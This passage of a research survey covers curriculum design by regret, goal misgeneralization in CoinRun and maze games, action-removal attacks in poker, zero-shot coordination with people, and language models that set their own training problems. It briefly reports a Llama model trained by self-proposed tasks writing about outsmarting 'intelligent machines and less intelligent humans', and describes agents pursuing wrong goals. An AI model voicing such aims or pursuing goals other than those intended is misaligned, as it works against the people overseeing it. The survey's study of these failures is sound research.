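Learnability has a different weakness, which is that it gives a score of zero to levels that can be solved but that the agent always fails, even though these levels have the highest possible regret. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for this reason, and adds that PAIRED's antagonist can also estimate regret badly. Levels that the agent always fails are among the most important for reliability. Practice on levels of medium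 difficulty may help the agent learn to solve them, but only if there are suitable levels in between.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case. Three of its four authors also worked on the 2024 study. Mead and colleagues accept that the usual estimates of regret favour levels the agent already solves, but they propose a better estimate rather than replacing regret with learnability. Their mazes contained a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent could ignore both, but in a few the door blocked the only route to the goal. Agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did poorly in tests where they needed the key.

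The new estimate looks for the most promising point that the agent reached. If nothing in the level is random, the agent could repeat its moves up to that point and continue from there, so the best attainable score is at least what it expects to score from there. If *V* is the true expected score under the current policy, *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards, then

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{t}V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

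Suppose an agent's expected score is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.7 when it picks up the key, but it then wanders off and fails. Ignoring the discount, the regret is at least 0.4, even though the attempt scored nothing. PLR did much better in the key mazes with this estimate of regret than with the older ones. The advantage was even larger for a new generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, though training with that generator took about four times as long.

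In practice, the value estimate may be too high, which could make an impossible level look promising. Mead and colleagues therefore set the estimate to zero if the agent has never solved the level. As a result, the method again misses solvable levels that the agent always fails.

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to which levels an agent should train on. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes regret stagnation, in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret above zero however well the agent plays. For example, an agent that can't see which of two doors leads to the goal will sometimes lose time on the wrong one. A generator that selects levels for high regret may keep choosing such levels even though the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

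### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new level because it lacks the skill to get through, or because it gets through competently but heads for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralization. The agent's "goal" here is whatever its behaviour appears to aim at, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

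Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

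The trained agents didn't ignore the coin completely, since they missed it somewhat less often than would an agent that couldn't see it and could only touch it by accident. But the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was high near the end of the level with or without it.

In a further test, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. Yet the value estimate was highest just before the wall, and an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The agent's policy was to move right and its value estimate favoured the wall, but it had not learned to look for the coin.

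Agents can learn to pursue the wrong object as well as the wrong place. In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect keys they didn't need.

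### Why more levels from the same generator can't help

Let *R* be the reward for collecting the coin and *R*′ an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level. In every level from the original generator, the agent gets either both rewards or neither. For any policy π and any distribution *D* over those levels, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[R(\pi,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[R'(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

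An agent that always runs to the end gets a perfect score in 100,000 levels and would get one in 100 million, so it never loses reward for doing so. Choosing levels by regret doesn't help either, because the agent's regret is zero in every level the generator can build. The rule the agent learns then depends on what is easier for the network to learn, and "move right" is probably easier than "find the coin".

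KataGo's self-play produced a few rings of stones, so longer training would at least have produced more. The CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, however long the agent trains. This gap in the data comes from the developers' choice of generator, not from the agent's own play.

Changing the level generator helps, sometimes even when the change is small. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins everywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position over a gradually larger area, and agents kept heading for the corner until that area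 was quite large.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. An agent continued learning in levels where the coin was in a different place, without any information about rewards in those levels, and it learned to collect the coin. This remedy still requires data from outside the original generator, so somebody has to know what kind of level is missing.

Sometimes the training data don't determine what the right behaviour would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This would be a failure if the developers had wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, but the training levels were consistent with both goals.

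### Regret as a remedy for wrong goals

If the generator produces levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one, even very rarely, choosing levels by regret could make them common in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied when this works. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do badly on it, as measured by the right goal.

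If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the best policy, so it may well stop with such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can end this way whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training tolerates.

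Minimax regret doesn't have this weakness, because a single distinguishing level, however rare, gives the agent a large worst-case regret. If training gets within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score on any mixture of the available levels is within 0.01 of the best attainable. The simplest version of the proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be the best in every level, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero.

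The researchers tested this in three maze games on small grids. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to find the dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

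Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. Regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version of PLR and ACCEL that the researchers tried worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

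Exact regret is rarely available, though. In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels. The estimate relied on the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level. Distinguishing levels in this game had few chests, and the agent seldom got a high score in one by luck. The estimate therefore put both the best attainable score and the regret too low, so ACCEL neglected the levels that would have corrected the agent. This supports Rutherford and colleagues' view that the weak point is poor estimates of regret, not the idea of regret itself.

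Selecting levels by regret also works only if the generator can produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method worked when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When the researchers allowed edits that could make this change, agents trained with ACCEL could learn the right goal even when the share started at zero. Developers then don't need to know what the wrong goal is, as long as the generator is flexible enough to produce levels that expose it.

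The method also needs the reward to be correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. This is easy to arrange in a maze with cheese. In a practical task, a reward written by people is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, and choosing levels by regret would then make the agent practise the mistake. Nobody appears to have tested whether choosing levels by learnability prevents wrong goals. It might do worse than regret, because an agent that always ran to the wrong corner would never succeed in a distinguishing level, which would give that level a learnability of zero.

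### Levels from a learned world model

A neural network could be a more flexible generator. A world model, for example, is a network trained on recordings of a game to predict what the screen will show after each action. An agent can practise in the network's predictions without playing the game itself.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) combined a world model with PLR in seven games, including CoinRun. For each game, the researchers trained the model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, with play ranging from expert to random. The agent practised only in short episodes generated by the world model. PLR chose which recorded moments the episodes started from and how long they lasted. The researchers then tested the agent in levels that weren't in the recordings.

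In CoinRun, the agent scored 6.20 on average, compared with 5.36 for one that practised from random starting points in the same world model and 5.31 for one that imitated the recordings. The gains over the best method without a world model ranged from 17% in CoinRun to 48% in the game Jumper. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

These tests measure skill in new levels of the usual kind, and don't show whether the agent learned to look for the coin. A world model trained on levels where the coin is always at the end has no examples of a coin anywhere else. The rewards in its generated episodes come from another network trained on the same recordings. Even if the world model generated a coin halfway through a level, the reward network might still predict the reward at the end. A learned generator could therefore repeat the ambiguity that misled the agents in CoinRun, without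 the game's real rules to correct it.

As future work, Mead and colleagues suggest using a regret estimate to guide a world model as it generates what the agent sees during exploration. A world model trained on much broader data might reflect the fact that coins can lie anywhere, but developers would still need a reliable way to reward the agent for collecting them.

### When the rules change after training

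The actions available to an agent can change as well as the levels, for example when a robot's motor fails or an online service withdraws a function. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied this using small poker games and two grid games. An attacker removed some of one player's legal actions and learned by trial and error which removals did the most damage.

The harm from removing a self-play agent's actions depended on which actions were removed and when. In Leduc, a poker game with six cards, the agent lost 0.10 points per hand with no actions removed, 1.17 when actions were removed at random, and 2.57 when an attacker chose which to remove. In the largest version, with 40 cards, it lost 0.09, 0.63 and 3.00 under the same three conditions. In a game where one player had to reach a goal while another tried to catch it, removing the action "up" everywhere did no harm, because the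 player found another route. Choosing a different action to remove in each position lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

Most of these results don't show how an agent copes with an unexpected rule change, because the actions were also missing during part of its training. Losing actions makes the game harder for any player, however well prepared. Kujur ran one comparison that separates the two cases, using a simpler learning method in Leduc:

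| When the actions were missing | Average score per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in testing | −0.58 |
| In further training and testing | −2.65 |
| In new training from scratch and testing | −2.71 |

Only the second row measures the effect of a rule change made after training. The loss there is real but much smaller than the headline figures. Further training made the result worse, probably because the opponent was also learning and could exploit a player with fewer options. The −0.58 reflects both the agent's lack of preparation and the greater difficulty of the game. A researcher could separate the two by calculating the best score attainable against the same opponent under the new rules, then measuring how far the agent falls short of it.

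Kujur also tried preparing agents by removing random actions during training. In one version, this reduced the average loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but both figures are uncertain enough that the gain may be due to chance. In another version, training with a set of fixed random removals didn't help. Random removals seldom take away the action that matters most in a decisive position, so agents get little practice at coping without it.

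## Agents that have to cooperate with strangers

An agent may know the level and the rules but not its partner. Players who share a goal often have several equally good ways to reach it, but do badly if they choose different ones. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. A convention is a way of playing that works only if the partners share it. In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy of itself that always shares its conventions, so the agent gets no practice with partners who don't.

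### What a shared goal takes away

In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the same value, and a strategy from any of them guarantees a player at least that value on average against any opponent. Two programs that have learned different equilibria can therefore play each other without either doing worse. When the players share a goal, equilibria can differ in value, and players following two different equilibria can fail completely when paired, even if both equilibria are good.

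A program gains from an opponent's mistakes but loses from a partner's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the competitive one, the program makes a move that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, the program makes a move that would earn 8 points if its partner also chose correctly, but the partner chooses wrongly and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

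Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play in a competitive game keeps producing new situations to train on, because a copy earns reward by exploiting the learner's mistakes. In a cooperative game, once two copies have a convention that works, neither gains by trying another. The argument that self-play removes its own weaknesses therefore doesn't apply to cooperative games, which have no opponent rewarded for exploiting them.

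### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They get 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Nothing distinguishes the first nine levers from one another.

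Suppose two players must pull the same one of ten levers, and a match is worth 1 on the first nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. If the partner pulls lever *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and a match there gives a reward of *r*<sub>i</sub>, the average reward for pulling that lever is *p*<sub>i</sub>*r*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose also that a self-play agent starts by pulling every lever about 10% of the time, except that its random starting weights put lever 4 at 12%. The average reward is then 0.12 for lever 4, about 0.10 for the others in the first nine, and about 0.09 for the tenth. Training makes the agent pull lever 4 more often, which raises that lever's average reward further, until both copies always pull it and score 1.

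A second training run might settle on lever 7 in the same way. Each agent gets a perfect score with its own copy, but the two score nothing when paired with each other. If every run is equally likely to end on any of the nine, two separately trained agents match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average.

An agent that expects to meet a stranger should pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that two players can pick out without agreeing beforehand. If both reason this way, they get 0.9. Self-play that finds the best score for the team never settles on this lever, because 0.9 is less than the best score of 1.

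The advice holds only if the stranger is likely enough to pull the tenth lever too. If the stranger pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the tenth lever earns 0.9*q* on average and each of the others earns (1 − *q*)/9. The tenth is better whenever *q* is above about 0.11. It would earn nothing with an agent from ordinary self-play, which never pulls it.

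### Other-Play and the card game Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent as if it and its partner had no way to agree on labels. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping levers 4 and 7. In each training game, the method relabels the game at random for the partner:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2}))\big]$$

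Here *J* is the expected joint score, π<sup>1</sup> and π<sup>2</sup> are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random from the full set Φ. An agent that always pulls lever 4 now plays with a copy that might pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so an agent that pulls it scores 0.9. In the experiment, Other-Play agents learned to pull the tenth lever and scored 0.9 both with themselves and with agents from other runs.

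Hanabi was a harder test. In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for at most 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player. A private code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then stops working.

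Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Two of the methods also had the agents predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
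| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the middle column are nearly identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer one method to another. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent, while the other responded to it by playing its second card.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. They lost all their lives, which ends the game, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with versions of itself that differed only in their random seed. A good cross-play score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with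 people, because similar programs can arrive at a convention that people don't share.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the symmetries it knows about. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that Other-Play doesn't remove because it works however the colours are shuffled. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) also point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard if nobody supplies them.

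### Sharing a kitchen with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of these games and used it as a practice partner for some agents. A second network, trained on the other half, served as a test partner.

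Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. They did much worse with the test partner, and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The test partner's weaker play explains only part of the drop, since an agent trained with that partner did far better. Agents trained with the practice partner came closer to that agent's score.

Sixty people then played with the agents. Agents trained with the practice partner scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than it had been with the test partner, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The main analysis leaves out 41 games. Some were broken, and in others people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite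 statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

The self-play agents seemed to fail because their conventions didn't match people's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, an agent usually acted as if both cooks would go round in one direction, and it kept colliding with its human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, agents used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

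Some people may not want the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and so makes tomato soup, although it takes more moves. An agent whose training partners had all made onion soup ruined the tomato soup.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that a single agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, closer to those people use. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> different solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time, so it could not rely on a fixed sequence of moves, such as going to the third square from the left, and had to learn what the task required.

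Eighty people tested the agents in two of the original kitchens. Jha and colleagues had kept both out of the multi-kitchen agent's training, while its main competitors had trained in them. The multi-kitchen agent scored higher than one trained with a pool of self-play partners, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and learns to predict its moves. But people rated the multi-kitchen agent higher than any competitor, and it bumped into its human partners least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which may have lowered its score. In 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar programs as partners, E3T and the agent trained with a pool scored nothing.

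This is the best evidence that self-play can produce good partners without human data, but it doesn't show that varied levels always prevent arbitrary conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Jha and colleagues' method in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped with new goal positions, but when the partner was also new, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method. As with the levers, both goals were equally good and each training run could develop its own way of choosing.

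Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained several agents by Jha and colleagues' method, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent with all of these copies. The new agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next move, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five other agents. It got the highest average score, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study didn't include E3T, which had scored highest with people in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the new agent would beat E3T.

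Two other papers from 2026 also tested new methods with people. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used a cooking game in which players see only part of the kitchen. Its agent tries to infer what the partner intends to do. It scored highest with 66 people and was most often their first choice among three agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues block off some situations during training so that the agent experiences partners who play less well. They also report strong results with people.

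All these studies used short games and compared a new method with a few others. Most larger comparisons still use programs, not people, as partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) proposes a study to check whether agents that rank highest in cross-play also rank highest with human partners.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

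The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so temporary allies have to expect the same attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can communicate only through their moves.

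Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA averaged 78% of the points against top human players, after a correction for luck. An agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so DORA was still exploitable and well short of an equilibrium. However, it didn't need to share any conventions with the people it beat.

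The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play with six copies of another, so an agent as good as the others would average 14.3% of the points. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One agent | Six copies of | Average score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
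| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average among human-like programs, while SearchBot hardly scored at all among copies of DORA, so it is hard to call either simply the stronger player. The last two rows show that two runs of the same method, differing only in random seed, also produced agents that couldn't work with each other. This suggests that DORA's difficulty was not just with human habits.

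### A penalty for leaving human play

More self-play would not tell DORA which conventions people use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, make the point with language: an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Their next agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play:

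$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s expected score, and π<sub>−i</sub> is the other players' policies. The fixed policy τ<sub>i</sub> comes from a network trained to imitate human games. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the player's policy is from τ<sub>i</sub>, and λ<sub>i</sub> sets the size of the penalty. Magnetic mirror descent uses a similar term, but usually to pull a policy towards random play.

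If the value *Q*(*a*) of each move were known and fixed, the best policy under this penalty would be

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the agent plays B about 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 nearly always. The penalty therefore matters most when moves are about equally good, which is also where conventions matter most, and the agent can still depart from human habits when it has enough to gain.

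Diplodocus models players as following human habits to different degrees, so when it plans, it draws their λ, which sets that degree, from a range of values. It chooses its own moves with a small λ, so it looks for a strong reply to fairly human play from the others.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and a program trained only to beat an imitation of human players. In a tournament of 200 games, each program played 50 games against six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, the program trained against the imitation averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. With standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but it is unclear whether it was better than the program trained against the imitation or the best people.

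Starting from human data is not enough. Bakhtin and colleagues also took networks trained on human games and trained them further by self-play without a penalty. The resulting agent's moves drifted away from human ones as training went on. In a test with a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

### What the human reference costs

Records of human games give training a target that stays fixed as the agent changes. Researchers can also use them to measure how far the agent has drifted from human play, by checking how often it predicts people's moves in games it wasn't trained on. In Go, the rules determine the right move in a position, whoever the opponent is, but in a cooperative game the right move can depend on the partner's convention. Training therefore needs information about likely partners that the rules don't provide.

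An agent pulled towards human play may also learn people's mistakes, or never find better ways to play. AlphaGo Zero easily beat a network of the same design that had learned to predict expert moves, and DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without any human data. A pull towards human play is least useful in two-player games like these. In seven-player Diplomacy, it did not visibly weaken play. The version of Diplodocus trained with the stronger pull did about as well as the version with the weaker pull, both with people and with programs.

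A recent experiment in Hanabi measures the loss more directly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of the conventions used by a group of human players, and had the models turn it into a program that plays the game. They then trained a neural network by self-play, with an added incentive to choose the same moves as this program. The table compares this network with one trained by ordinary self-play with a large entropy bonus.

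| Partner | Self-play | Self-play with human conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| Agents from separate runs | 24.43 | 24.14 |
| Programs trained on human games | 11.64 | 21.75 |
| A program that follows the group's conventions | 4.41 | 21.97 |

The network scored 0.2 points lower with its own copy but about 10 and 18 points higher with the two kinds of human-like partner. The self-play agent's cross-play score of 24.43 was again no indication of how poorly it would do with them. But these partners were all programs, and Chirra and colleagues caution that the results aren't evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people.

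A human reference is also limited by the data behind it. In two of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the network meant to imitate people did so poorly, and the researchers suspect this is why training with it brought little benefit there. The network's habits were also fixed, whereas real people adapted to the agent during a game.

People do not all share the same conventions either. Chirra and colleagues also tested the language models' programs without the extra self-play. The written conventions raised all four models' scores with the program that follows those conventions, in one case from 14.87 to 20.25. With the programs trained on human games, two models' scores rose and two fell.

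## Language models that write their own training tasks

Language models learn to reason partly by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes out a solution, a program compares the final answer with the right one, and training makes successful solutions more likely. People usually supply the problems, but since 2025 several research groups have had models write them too, so the training data depend on the model, much as in self-play.

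In most of these methods, the model acts as both a proposer, which writes a problem, and a solver, which attempts it several times. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. Training usually compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem, so the solver learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Methods that choose game levels by regret or learnability are based on similar reasoning.

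### Checking answers by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles on tasks about short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different.
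2. Python runs the program twice. The system keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids a list of risky software packages.
3. The solver predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answers, and the model trains on its rewards from both roles.

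If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right in four out of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.5, and one it gets right only once gives 0.875. The reward is highest for problems the solver rarely solves, but zero for those it never solves.

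Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. The average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

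Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random weights, these models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so some of the improvement probably came from using existing knowledge more reliably. Learning which problems to set added only 1.4 percentage points for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 46.8% with the full method and 45.4% with a version that trained only the solver.

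Python checks the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way sometimes produced worrying passages, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### Checking answers by agreement

Most questions don't come with a program that can settle the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used the solver's own answers as the standard. They started with two copies of a model and trained one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the proposer's reward is

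$$r=\max\!\big(0,\;1-2\,\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert-\text{repetition penalty}\big)$$

Suppose five of the ten answers to a problem are 12. Before the penalty, the problem gets the full reward of 1, whether or not 12 is right. The reward falls to 0.4 if eight answers agree and to 0 if all ten do. The penalty is the share of the batch with similar wording, so a problem loses 0.25 if a quarter of the batch resembles it.

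The proposer then writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and trains the solver to give the most common answer. This makes that answer even more common, which helps if it is right. If five of the ten answers share the same mistake and only three are right, training reinforces the mistake.

The method worked well at first. Over three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on mathematics tests and from 26.3% to 31.2% on general reasoning tests. With an untrained proposer, the scores rose only to 45.0% and 28.5%. The model's own problems were nearly as useful as a set of human-labelled ones. Training on the human set gave better scores on six of ten tests, but never by more than 3.5 points.

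The labels got worse as the problems got harder. The most common answer was right for 79% of the problems kept in the first round and 63% in the third, according to GPT-4o, a stronger model. This is a more serious form of the moving-target problem than in board games, where the rules at least score the end of each game correctly. Every model that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse with more rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

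Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round than with separate models, and its test scores began to fall after the first round.

### What the rules of a game supply

In Go, the rules determine which positions are possible and who has won. A player can create a hard problem only by reaching it through legal moves, and benefits only if the opponent makes a mistake. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written question has no such constraint. An ambiguous question can split the solver's answers as evenly as a difficult one, so the proposer in R-Zero can earn a full reward for either.

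One solution is to keep using games for training. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a very small poker game and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and was rewarded only for the result. Liu and colleagues then tested it on eight sets of reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, that it hadn't seen in training.

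With self-play, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached only 39.7%. Self-play on the poker game alone raised the score to 43.4%, so training on a narrow game can improve performance on different tasks. Models that had already had more training improved less. Llama 3.1 gained 2 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4.

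Learners seem to benefit from a changing opponent. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Patwa's Big 2 agent also learned less from a predictable opponent. In self-play, the learner won 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. This may reflect steady progress, but versions that cycle through strategies can also keep beating their recent predecessors.

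Because the model plays both sides, its results also depend on which role it has. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good play. The training method therefore subtracts the average result for that role in that game from each result. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

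Success in a new game depended heavily on the opponent. A model trained only on negotiation, which hadn't practised Pig Dice, won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice against Gemini 2.0 Flash but 1.1% against the models trained on the other two games.

### Filtering tasks or correcting rewards

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that whether this kind of training breaks down depends more on which tasks enter the training data than on the design of the rewards, which researchers have often blamed. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. To separate the two effects, Pu and Weng's team varied the rewards while switching a filter on and off. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

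The solver's reward depended on either Python's output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer's reward was the share of attempts that failed, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where each program has only one possible output. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

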